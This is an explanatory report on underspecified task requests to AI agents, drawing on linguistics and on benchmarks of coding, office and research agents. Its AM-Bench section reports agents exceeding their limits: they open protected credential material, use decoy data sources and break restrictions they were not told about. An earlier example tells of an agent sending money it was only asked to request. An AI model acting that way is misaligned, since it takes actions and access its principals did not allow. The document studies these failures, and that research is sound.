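# How users write task requests for AI agents and what they leave unstated

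## What a task request is and when an omission matters

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to operate other software. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, run code, send e-mail and move money. The model picks a tool, receives the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it gives a final answer or asks the user a question. People give agents jobs that they might otherwise give to an assistant or a junior colleague, often in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

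A task request is the message in which a user hands over a piece of work. It does not include later corrections or standing instructions that the agent reads in every session. The intent is the result the user wants, including any conditions the request leaves out. For example, a user whose agent has access to the company's files and e-mail might type, "Update the supplier list and send it to Maria." The user has a fairly definite result in mind, but the request leaves most of it out.

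When a request leaves something out, the agent still does something about it, such as opening one list and not another, or writing to a particular address. What the agent does about a matter the request leaves open is its default. Often nobody chose that default. It may come from whichever file the agent opened first, from convention, or from patterns the model learned in training. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to three "deep research" agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The words in the agents' searches then came less often from the user's question, and in most comparisons more of them couldn't be traced to the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. This is consistent with a model falling back on its training, though the measure is indirect. The agents usually gave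 no sign that they had noticed anything missing.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and know that they share. A fact the agent can look up is therefore not always common ground. For example, an agent may be able to open the staff directory and find two Marias in it, but if the user has forgotten the second one, her existence is not common ground.

### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

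A request is underspecified when its words and the available context together allow several courses of action, not all of which the user would accept. "Book a meeting room for Thursday" is complete if only one room is free, but it is underspecified if three are free and only one has the screen the user needs. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) likewise treats underspecification as dependent on both the request and its context, while it treats ambiguity as a property of language.

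An ambiguous word or sentence has more than one meaning. "E-mail the suppliers with the late invoices" may mean writing to the suppliers whose invoices are late, or sending the late invoices to all the suppliers. In "Drop the small suppliers", the word "small" is vague. It has one meaning but no exact cutoff, like "heap", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity. The same entry notes that "uncle" covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother without being ambiguous. The word doesn't specify which parent, and much of what the supplier request leaves open is unspecified in the same way.

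Ambiguity and vagueness can both make a request underspecified, and context can often resolve both, but not all researchers use the terms this way. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" only for missing information without which the agent cannot succeed, and treats a request with several valid readings as a separate problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts ambiguous and missing information in one category. The broader usage is more useful for studying what users leave out because, whether information is ambiguous or missing, the agent does one of several things when the user wanted a particular one.

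### Why every request leaves something out

Nobody could write a request that leaves nothing out. The user did not tell the agent to keep the list in its current language, to leave the other files where they are, not to invent suppliers, or to send the list this week rather than next year. Including every such instruction would make the request pages long and slow to read.

The classic account of how much to say is *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher H. P. Grice. He argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and he expressed that expectation as a set of maxims. Two of them concern Quantity: a speaker should be as informative as the current purpose of the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. Grice doubted the second because saying too much might only waste time, though it can also raise side issues or lead the listener to look for a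 point in the extra detail. He gave the example of a car repair, in which someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice framed the maxims for exchanging information and noted that the scheme would have to be broadened to cover directing the actions of others, which is what a task request does.

How much is "required" depends on the listener. Nine words may be enough for a colleague who sends Maria this list every quarter, but far too few for a temp on their first morning. The maxim also gives omissions a meaning. A listener who trusts the speaker to say enough will conclude from the name alone that only one Maria is worth considering. That inference is usually sound, but it fails when the speaker has forgotten the other Maria. Grice warned that someone who quietly falls short of a maxim will in some cases mislead.

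Speakers in conversation mostly do not have to know in advance how much to say, because the listener reacts. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding: both people work towards a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", and answers no only after he says yeah. On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara gave some evidence that she understood it. How much evidence people want depends on the stakes. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant needs less assurance that the friend has understood if he will be at the bar anyway.

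Grounding explains why short, imperfect requests are normally efficient. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that speaker and listener try to keep their joint effort low. Using a rough phrase and letting the listener ask a quick question often takes the pair less effort than the speaker would need to come up with a perfect phrase alone. When pairs in their experiment repeatedly referred to the same odd figure, the descriptions shrank from a whole clause about a person ice skating with two arms out to "the ice skater", because the omitted details had become common ground.

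All this depends on a listener who reacts while the speaker is still there. Clark and Brennan compared how different media help with grounding. People talking face to face can see and hear each other, and each message arrives as the other person produces it. E-mail lacks both advantages, but the sender can revise a message before sending it and the receiver can reread it. Repairs that depend on the other person take more effort, so a writer has reason to take more care beforehand. Clark and Brennan were describing communication between people, but a typed task request shares much of this, above all when the user leaves after sending it. An agent can ask a question within seconds and then wait an hour for the answer. In conversation, starting on the right next step counts as evidence of understanding. When an agent starts, that evidence may be in a log that the user never opens, so the first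 thing the user sees is the finished work.

### What the supplier request leaves open

The request "Update the supplier list and send it to Maria" leaves at least six things unstated. The table lists each one with the most likely place to find the answer.

| Left open | Where the answer probably lies |
|---|---|
| Which list | In the files: one spreadsheet that colleagues edited last week, next to several old copies |
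| Which Maria | In the e-mail history, if the user writes to only one; otherwise in the user's head |
| What source to update it from | In the files, as invoices and supplier letters; which of them counts when they disagree may be only in the user's head |
| Whether bank details may go out | In common convention, which is against sending them to anyone who does not need them; whether Maria needs them is in the user's head |
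| How accurate it must be | In convention, for correct names and working addresses; beyond that, perhaps nowhere yet |
| What it is for | In the user's head |

An omission is recoverable if the agent can find the answer in files, tools or common convention without asking the user. Here, asking which spreadsheet the user means would waste time, because the agent can tell from the modification dates.

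Some answers exist only in the user's head, so the agent has to ask or guess. Asking works only if the user can answer. *Asking What Matters (2026)*, a study of coding agents, found that the questions users can answer tend to be about behaviour they can observe, at a suitable technical depth, and not about internal details they don't know. Our user can probably say whether former suppliers belong on the list, but may not know which field of the accounting database holds the current addresses.

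Users sometimes leave something out because they haven't decided it yet, and in these cases a draft is more useful than a question. Suppose forty of the suppliers have had no order for three years, and the user has never thought about whether to keep them on the list. If the agent asks, the user may reply that the usual thing will do. The same user may have a firm opinion ten seconds after opening a draft list that includes all forty.

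Where each answer in the table can be found depends on the situation. If the company has one Maria, the agent can identify her from the directory, but if it has two, only the user may know which one is meant. The answers also depend on each other. If Maria is about to pay the suppliers, the file needs their bank details, and a wrong digit would be a serious error. If she is sending Christmas cards, the file should leave out the bank details, and the postal addresses need to be correct. One clause about the purpose would largely have settled two other rows.

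Agent researchers more often sort gaps by the role of the missing information. Huang and colleagues distinguish goals, context and constraints, and Pu and colleagues add inputs such as files and data sources. This helps users decide what to write, while sorting by where the missing information is shows what anyone can do about a gap after the request is sent. Wen and colleagues come close to this second approach when they argue that research agents should separate uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply.

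### When an omission does harm

An omission does harm only if the agent's default differs from what the user intended and nobody notices in time. If the user doesn't name a spreadsheet but the agent opens the right one, the omission does no harm. Omissions can still create more work for the agent. In the AM-Bench experiments, agents with unclear or missing context used about 174,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, compared with 107,000 for agents with full information. Huang and colleagues think one plausible reason is that the agents had to search through candidate sources.

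One can test by trial whether a default matches the intent. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise handle, at least in part, and ran agents on each altered version several times. They call a removal benign if the agents still succeeded every time, divergent if outcomes varied from run to run, and outcome-critical if the agents never succeeded. Of 233 altered versions of 13 office tasks, 15 were benign, 54 divergent and 146 outcome-critical. The remaining 18 had turned into different jobs. Pu and colleagues give the example of cutting "find me all users between the age of 18-34" down to "find me all users". The shorter request is clear, but an agent that follows it will reliably do the wrong thing. These counts don't estimate how often omissions cause problems in ordinary use, because the procedure favoured removing details that looked important and hard to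 guess.

The second condition is that the user may not notice the mistake in time to correct it. If the agent updates an old copy of the list and shows it to the user first, the mistake takes a minute to fix. If it e-mails the bank details to a Maria at another firm, nobody can take them back. One research team gives the example of an agent that is asked to request $30 from Daniel and sends him $30 instead. Payments and sent e-mails are hard to undo, and the user may not find out straight away.

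A wrong default can also produce a result that looks fine. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools) on 48 tasks. With full information, the agents completed 77.0% of runs, nearly always within the rules of the task. When the request left out the restrictions, they completed 77.5%, and every completed run broke a restriction the agent had not been told about. Again, the rate of violations means little for an ordinary office, since the designers had put forbidden tools and data within reach. The more general finding is that completion did not drop, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have had no warning. Wen and colleagues found something similar in research reports. Removing details from the question made the answers cover less of what the user needed, but for the two agents whose citations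 they could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before.

An agent that states its assumption gives the user a chance to catch a wrong one, but this helps less than it might seem. In three of four conditions tested by Wen and colleagues, runs where the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs where it showed no sign of noticing the gap. The most likely explanation is that agents mention a gap mainly when it is serious, and in those cases it would have been better to ask the user a question.

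Users leave out things that turn out to matter for three reasons. The first is that they think the matter is already known. Someone who deals with the same Maria every day doesn't consider that the company has another, and in experiments people overrate how well others have understood them. The second is that they take a standard for granted. Hardly anyone writes "spell the names correctly" or "keep the bank details private", because a competent person would do so anyway. Both reasons lead to unsaid requirements, which the user already holds but did not write down. The third reason is that the user has not decided. Whether the forty dormant suppliers stay on the list is an undecided requirement, which even a careful user could not have put in the request.

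## Missing task information in coding requests

Researchers have measured what users leave out of their requests more closely in programming than in other kinds of agent work. Coding agents keep logs of what users typed, and programmers write automated tests that can check whether a fix works.

### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions between developers and coding agents from public code repositories on GitHub. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the code they finally saved. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with about 229,000 user messages. Users wanted the agent to explain existing code in 18% of those messages, while writing new code and fixing bugs each accounted for only about 12%.

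The developers in SWE-chat took up a new tool early and agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not write like other users. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. SWE-chat also probably contains too few of the requests that went worst, because the log never reaches the public repository if a developer throws away everything the agent produced.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions to examine what a first request contains. Of the opening messages, 1,589 asked for new code or a bug fix. People had not written most of these. The coding agent Claude Code had drafted 523 of them as plans in its planning mode, and a tool called Conductor had wrapped text around the prompt in another 221. Kim and colleagues removed these and some smaller groups, including messages that gave only a link to a bug report, which left 718 requests.

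The 718 requests contain only what people typed, which can be less than what an agent receives. In about a third of the 1,589 sessions, the agent started from a drafted plan, which may well include details the user never typed. Kim and colleagues also left out context files and other documents when they measured length.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues took 1,229 problem statements from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each benchmark task gives an agent a repository and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on GitHub. The agent changes the code and succeeds if the result passes tests it has not seen. The researchers used a language model to sort the text of every request into fields based on GitHub's standard issue forms. The fields for a bug report are the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and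 anything else. The fields for a feature request are the requested feature, the motivation and anything else.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug reports: reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug reports: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug reports: other | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
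| Feature requests: other | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Almost all the requests, real and benchmark, stated the problem or the feature. Of the real requests, 88% added nothing else, or only material from the "other" field, such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. In the two most important rows, only about 23 of 427 real bug reports stated the desired behaviour, and only about 26 of 291 feature requests gave a motivation.

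The gap is real but probably somewhat exaggerated, for two reasons. First, the sorting instructions put each line of text into exactly one field. An issue form has a separate heading for expected behaviour, but someone typing into a chat box may write "the total should be in euros, not dollars", which contains both the complaint and the desired result but can be counted as only one of them. Second, human checkers judged 93.2% of the assignments for real requests fully appropriate, and errors in the rest could easily change a figure as low as 5.4%, though they can't explain a gap of 68 points.

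The other reason is that Kim and colleagues merged the separate "Requirements" text that comes with SWE-bench Pro tasks into the problem statement before sorting it. This text describes the behaviour that the tests will check, so some of the desired behaviour on the benchmark side was probably never in the original issue.

Real requests contained few kinds of information, but they were not especially short. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks, so the typical gap in length is much smaller than the gap in content. One likely explanation is pasted error output, which the sorting scheme counts as part of the problem. A developer can paste forty lines of error messages without saying what the program should do.

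### The same repair with different information

To test which omissions matter, Kim and colleagues took benchmark tasks and changed only the request, keeping the repository, the accepted repair and the tests the same. Comparing an agent's results on real requests and benchmark problems would not have shown this, because the two differ in many ways besides the information they contain.

*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier paper by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2026), also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble developers' messages. According to Kim and colleagues, its rewriting changed several properties of each request at once. A lower score could therefore come from lost information, a different style or both.

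The researchers could remove a field only from tasks that had it, and only 302 of the 1,229 problems contained every field. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, which the researchers filled in from the container, the sealed copy of the software in which the agent works. After quality checks, they had 381 tasks (192 bug reports and 189 feature requests). A language model rewrote the text in a casual, imperative style but left code and error messages unchanged.

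In the first experiment, seven models worked on requests with the same mix of content as the real ones. About three quarters contained only the problem or feature, and the rest added material from the "other" field. Every model solved fewer tasks than with the original text, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. The average solve rate fell by 9.1 points for bug reports and 3.7 points for feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more per task, which suggests that they looked for the missing information and often failed to find it.

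The second experiment used four of the models and removed the fields one at a time. The table below adds them back in reverse order, starting with what most real users write. Its example is an invented bug report about a small program that exports the company's supplier list. Each percentage is the four models' average result on the 192 real bugs when the request contained the field in that row and all the fields above it.

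| Field | Text in the invented report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "The supplier export crashes when a supplier has no e-mail address. Fix it." | 46% |
| Desired behaviour | "Those suppliers should still be in the file, with an empty e-mail column." | 54% |
| Reproduction steps | "Run export.py on suppliers_test.csv. Row 14 has no address." | 55% |
| Environment | "Python 3.12 on Windows 11." | 54% |
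| Other | "Priya noticed it on Tuesday." | 56% |

Desired behaviour accounted for nearly all of the difference in success rate. Removing it lowered the four models' success rates by 7.1 to 8.9 points (8.0 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for each model. In further runs with the two DeepSeek models, adding desired behaviour to requests that already contained other fields raised the success rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points. Reproduction steps did not replace it, because they show how to make the program fail but not what it should do instead.

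An agent could stop the crash in the invented report by leaving the e-mail column empty, dropping the supplier from the file, or halting with a clear error message, but a user who needs a complete list will accept only the first. Similarly, one of the RealSWE requests is to fix an error that Sphinx, a program for producing documentation, reports when two glossary terms differ only in capital letters. The request leaves unstated whether the two spellings should count as two terms or one.

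Removing the reproduction steps, environment and other material together lowered performance by only 1.8 points on average, and no single removal caused a significant loss. One model did significantly better without the environment details. These were mostly recoverable omissions, as defined in the previous section. The agent can run the program until it crashes, and it can check which version of Python is installed. It also still had the error message, which was part of the problem description.

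The result for environment details may not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers took many of those details from the container, where the agent could always find them. If a bug appears only on a customer's laptop, "Windows 11" may be the most useful detail in the report, and the agent cannot look it up. Kim and colleagues accept that environment details and reproduction code can be essential for particular bugs.

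The corresponding test for feature requests removed the motivation. All four models did worse without it, by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three lost between 1.8 and 2.8, which could be chance. The evidence for the average drop is also borderline. Its confidence interval, 0.2 to 8.2 points, barely excludes zero, and a separate significance test gave a p-value of 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

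Kim and colleagues think the effect is smaller because a feature request already describes the desired behaviour. One of their examples asks the agent to add a "skip-checks" option to a command in the web framework Django, so the agent knows what to build. Knowing the motivation can still settle details, just as knowing why Maria wants the supplier list settles whether to include bank details.

Style hardly mattered. Rewriting the original text as a casual instruction, without removing anything, produced an average change of zero for bug reports and a drop of 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons was significant, so developers have little reason to rewrite a casual request as a formal bug report.

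Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) support RealSWE's result about style with a much larger study, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* They analysed 45,769 tasks that one model had attempted, usually several times each, and tried to predict success from the accepted repair, the repository and the wording of the request, including its length, sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns. The best predictors were how scattered the repair was and how large the repository was. Wording was among the leading predictors only for tasks of medium difficulty. The study doesn't test RealSWE's result about content, because its measures don't record whether a request stated the desired behaviour.

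### What the eight points measure

A statement of desired behaviour may help an agent partly because it reveals what the tests check. This is very likely for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the merged "Requirements" text describes the tested behaviour and most of it would naturally end up in the desired-behaviour field. Removing that field therefore took out some of the information that the benchmark's designers had supplied so that a solver could pass. SWE-bench Verified has no such text, so the desired behaviour there is whatever the person who filed the issue wrote. Comparing the effect in the two groups would show how much the added text contributes, but the eight-point average combines them.

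*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 90 features of 500 benchmark tasks. Only five were significantly related to agent failure, and all five concerned either what the tests demand or the description of the issue. Agents often failed even when they found the right place in the code. In one group of twelve tasks, the best agent found the correct file every time and edited it in ten, but it failed all twelve. In one failed repair, the agent tried to stop a value from changing, while the accepted repair dealt with the same symptom by letting the value change and making sure that the program did not save it.

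The overlap with the tests casts more doubt on the eight-point figure than on the advice to state the desired behaviour. If a user will accept only one of several repairs, stating the behaviour helps the agent satisfy that user, much as it helps the agent pass a test. For example, if the supplier export has to include every supplier, an agent that drops those without an address has failed, whether or not a test catches the omission. But a test may check something the user would not care about, such as the exact wording of an error message. Stating that wording helps an agent on the benchmark, but most users would gain nothing from it. The eight-point figure is probably too high for users who would be happy with any of several repairs.

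The experiment may also overstate the harm of real omissions because Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour from every bug report, including those where it was obvious. Real users can choose when to leave it out. A developer who reports that a page shows the wrong year doesn't need to add that it should show the right one, and doing so would go against Grice's second maxim of Quantity. The four models fixed 46% of the bugs without a statement of desired behaviour and 54% with it, so for most bugs the statement did not change the outcome. If users tend to include it when it matters, asking them for more would help less than the experiment suggests. Nobody has yet shown that they do, and it would be hard to tell from the roughly 23 examples in RealSWE's sample.

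Each agent in the test also had to work from a single message, so the experiment measures how often the first attempt is right. In SWE-chat, users pushed back on the agent's output after roughly 46% of their messages, which suggests that many requirements reach the agent in later turns. In real sessions, users can therefore make up for a sparse first message, though this takes them more time.

The seven models did not include the strongest systems available when the study appeared, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A better model might guess the desired behaviour more often. The results showed no such trend, as each model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score and the strongest lost about as large a share as the others. Still, these results are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

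### Leaving out goals, context or constraints

RealSWE provides little evidence about restrictions, such as an instruction not to touch the customer database, because the issue forms from which it takes its fields have no separate place for them. Tests also usually check what the finished code does, so an agent can pass them even after opening files it should have left alone.

AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark from the previous section, does cover restrictions. It divides the information in a request into three kinds. The goal is the final result, including what the agent has to deliver. The context is the people, files, data sources and working instructions the agent needs to reach it. The constraints are the rules on what the agent may do, what it may look at and what needs approval. For each of 48 tasks, the researchers wrote one complete version and six incomplete ones, each with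 one kind of information either ambiguous or missing.

The tasks come from two existing collections, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. Some are technical, such as repairing a Python installation or merging a code change, and others are office work, such as sorting e-mail or finding a time for a meeting. The five models were two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. Each model attempted every version of each task three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the averages.

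| Version of the request | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
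| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Huang and colleagues average the results for ambiguous and missing versions of each of the three kinds of gap. On average, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points. Gaps in the context cut completion by 51.3 points and added about 66,600 tokens per run. Gaps in the constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1. When the information was missing altogether, completion fell by 63.2 points for goals and compliance fell by 94.0 points for constraints.

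Agents did better with an unclear hint than with none in all three cases. For example, they finished the task within the rules in 25.0% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and in 12.5% when it was missing.

These drops are far larger than RealSWE's 6.4 points, mainly because AM-Bench removed more information. One AM-Bench task is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, but the correct answer is still a line count. The version with a missing goal names the file and lists what the agent must not do, but doesn't request anything. If the agent asked what the user wanted, it got no answer, so the run usually counted as incomplete. Hardly anyone sends a request like that on purpose. Over 99% of the real requests in RealSWE's sample stated the problem or the feature, although RealSWE had already excluded messages that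 didn't ask for a piece of work.

The context versions have a similar difficulty. In a task about a sales report, the complete request names the authoritative data source, the tool for submitting the result and the exact layout of the data. The version with missing context leaves out all three, so some agents may have calculated the right totals but failed because of how they submitted them. The tasks also contain decoys, such as an archive of related data that the agent is not supposed to treat as authoritative. In the one combination of model and harness that Huang and colleagues examined closely, agents called a decoy source in 1.2% of runs with the complete request and 75.3% with an ambiguous context. Agents in an office would face the same problem only if its files included similar decoys, such as several old copies of the supplier list.

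The results for missing constraints need the most caution. In a task about scheduling a customer meeting, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets". The version with missing constraints drops this ban and adds an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The tool descriptions also differ. One tool is described as exposing protected credentials in the complete version, but as a way to get the complete packet for the task in the other. An agent that opens the packet has therefore followed the request it was given. At least in this task, the experiment tests the effect of removing a ban together with that of encouraging the agent to do what the ban forbade. Nor is all the missing information the user's omission, because the warning about credentials was in a tool description, which users rarely write.

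A version of the test that removed only the ban would better measure how often agents break a rule that the user forgot to mention. Agents would probably still break some rules, because a coding agent is unlikely to learn from the code alone that, for example, the finance team has frozen one folder until Friday.

AM-Bench also provides evidence on whether stronger models will make omissions harmless, since it includes GPT-5.6, which RealSWE did not test. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models when the request was complete, but the two lowest when averaged over the six incomplete versions. This drop may be partly due to the scoring, which gives no credit for stopping to ask a question, and to the five-minute limit on each run. The ranking changed less in RealSWE, where MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second when the requests became realistic. A model's score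 on fully written tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will handle the requests that developers type.

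## Requirements the user has not yet worked out

The coding experiments in the previous section removed details from complete requests, so a right answer existed before the agent started. Real users may leave out a detail because they have not yet decided what they want, in which case there is no right answer for the agent to guess.

### Could the user have answered?

A requirement was unsaid if the user, when asked about it before the work began, could have answered from what they already knew or wanted. It was undecided if they would first have had to make up their mind.

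In the supplier example, the user had one Maria in mind all along and would have named her at once if asked, so that requirement was unsaid. Whether to keep the forty suppliers with no recent orders was undecided, and it still counts as undecided if the user thinks for a minute when asked and then drops them.

A harder case is a user who answers and later changes their mind. Suppose the agent asks how to order the list, and the user replies "alphabetically" without hesitating. When the list arrives, the user remembers that Maria's team works country by country and asks for that order instead. The user wanted alphabetical order before the work began and had only left it unsaid, but the wish for a list by country formed when they saw the result. The test therefore applies to each requirement separately. If it were applied to sorting as a whole, the user's first answer would make both requirements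 look unsaid.

When an agent asks how to sort a list, a user may say "alphabetically" rather than admit that they don't care. The answer alone doesn't show whether the user cared. Their reaction to a list in another order would help show this, since a user who wanted alphabetical order would complain and one who was only being polite wouldn't notice. Either way, the agent didn't misread the user by sorting the list alphabetically.

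### From a felt need to a stated question

Librarians dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels of need behind a question at the reference desk. The last column below illustrates each level with an invented history of the supplier request.

| Level | What the person has | Behind the supplier request |
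|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction, probably impossible to put into words | Something about the way the firm pays its suppliers is wrong |
| Conscious need | An ill-defined area of indecision, which comes out as a rambling statement | Payments keep going astray, perhaps because of old records, perhaps because of the new clerk |
| Formalized need | A rational statement in concrete terms | "Which of our supplier details are out of date?" |
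| Compromised need | The question recast to fit what the files can deliver | "Update the supplier list and send it to Maria." |

The compromised need is the most definite of the four and the furthest from what was bothering the person. Taylor thought that people who did not know the librarian well tended to start with it, sometimes by asking for a particular book or report. A skilled librarian worked back from there to the formalized need, or even to the conscious one. A precise request is therefore weak evidence that the user has worked out what they want, since even a perfect supplier list won't help if the trouble is the new clerk.

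Taylor also expected the need to change as the person received information. He treated an inquiry as an area of doubt that the librarian and the inquirer could negotiate, "not as a command". The librarians he interviewed tried to find out the subject, the purpose, something about the person asking, how the question fitted the way the files were organised, and what kind of answer would be acceptable. At some point a librarian might stop asking, run a brief search and show the inquirer the results, in effect a draft, with the question "Is this what you mean?"

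Some of the requirements that came out at the reference desk were ones the user already knew but hadn't stated. One librarian told Taylor about an engineer who wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals in plugs and jacks, then whether he meant soldered ones. He meant the wrapped type and had known this from the start, but the librarian needed experience of radio engineering to ask in the right terms.

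The four levels are useful terms, but they are not a research finding. Taylor credited them to earlier writing, described them as convenient points along a continuum, and said that no quantitative data about the process existed. They also fit some agent requests better than others. Someone using a research agent, like a person at a reference desk, is trying to describe something they do not know, while the user who wants a supplier list already knows a good deal about what they want.

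Fourteen years later, Nicholas Belkin, Robert Oddy and Helen Brooks built a theory of information retrieval around people who can't say what they are missing, a condition they called an anomalous state of knowledge. The 2003 lecture slides for *CS 6210*, a course at the National University of Singapore, define it as a state in which the user "is unable to specify precisely what is needed". This is a problem for any system that starts by asking for a clear query, because someone who could write one would already have done part of the research.

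### Research questions that needed a second attempt

Wen and colleagues collected recent examples of such questions by asking three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, to use a research agent called DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. The participants compared each answer with what they had expected and, if it fell short, rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. The agent could not hold a conversation, so each new attempt had to be a complete question. The final version is therefore a fairly good record of everything the researcher had found necessary to say.

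The study compared the first and final queries in 203 cases, and 176 of the final queries contained information missing from the first. Two authors read the pairs separately, labelled the new information and then agreed on three categories.

| Added in the final query | Example of the kind of detail | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A period, place, population or field | 45% |
| Terminology | The precise technical term | 37% |
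| Preferences | Criteria, comparisons or a format for the answer | 33% |

The categories cover 94% of the pairs, and 21% of the pairs lacked more than one kind of information.

The test for telling unsaid requirements from undecided ones is hard to apply to terminology, because whether a user "could have answered" depends partly on how someone asks. A researcher may have something definite in mind without knowing its name. They couldn't give the technical term if asked for it, but they might answer at once if asked to choose between two descriptions, as the engineer with the terminals was.

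The 176 pairs are better evidence about which kinds of detail users leave out than about how often they do so. The participants shared only questions that had failed on the first attempt, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to research questions in general. Three people in technical fields are also too few to show whether historians or nurses leave out scope more often than terminology.

### The same questions with the details removed

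Wen and colleagues then removed these three kinds of information from questions in existing benchmarks to measure the effect of each omission. GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, identified which kinds each question contained. For each kind it found, it wrote a version of the question without it, and it also wrote one version without any of them. It deleted scope and preferences but replaced technical terms with general ones, so that the name of a species became "a fungus". Two of the paper's authors checked all the versions by hand and corrected some.

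The researchers also ran the procedure on their own participants' final queries to check whether the shortened versions resembled what people type. They paired each shortened version with the participant's real first attempt and asked another model, GPT-4o, which one a human had written. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the style was realistic, but it is weaker evidence of whether the procedure removed the same details that the participants had left out.

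The experiment used 500 questions from a benchmark called ResearchQA and almost 400 from two others. Three agents answered both the complete and the shortened version of each question. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, are fairly small models trained for research, and the third was the general model GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question, so an answer could fully address the shortened question and still lose points. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

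| Benchmark and agent | Complete | Without preferences | Without scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA: DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA: GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA: Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
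| ScholarQA-Bench: Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench: DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench: GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench: Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Each kind of detail can be removed only from questions that contain it, so the three middle columns cover different subsets of questions and are only roughly comparable with the first column. The significance tests avoid this problem by comparing each shortened question with its own complete version. Removing scope and making terms vague each lowered the score significantly in seven of the nine rows, and removing preferences did so in four.

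That last result is partly due to the small sample. Only 150 questions contained preferences to remove, 27 of them in ResearchQA, compared with 477 that contained a scope. This is too little evidence to conclude that users can safely leave their preferences out.

Making all the applicable changes lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65% of the original, and the drop was significant in every row. But these figures apply to questions that leave out an unusual amount of information. The researcher had left out more than one kind of information in only about a fifth of the real pairs, so the columns with a single change better represent most of the first attempts in the logs.

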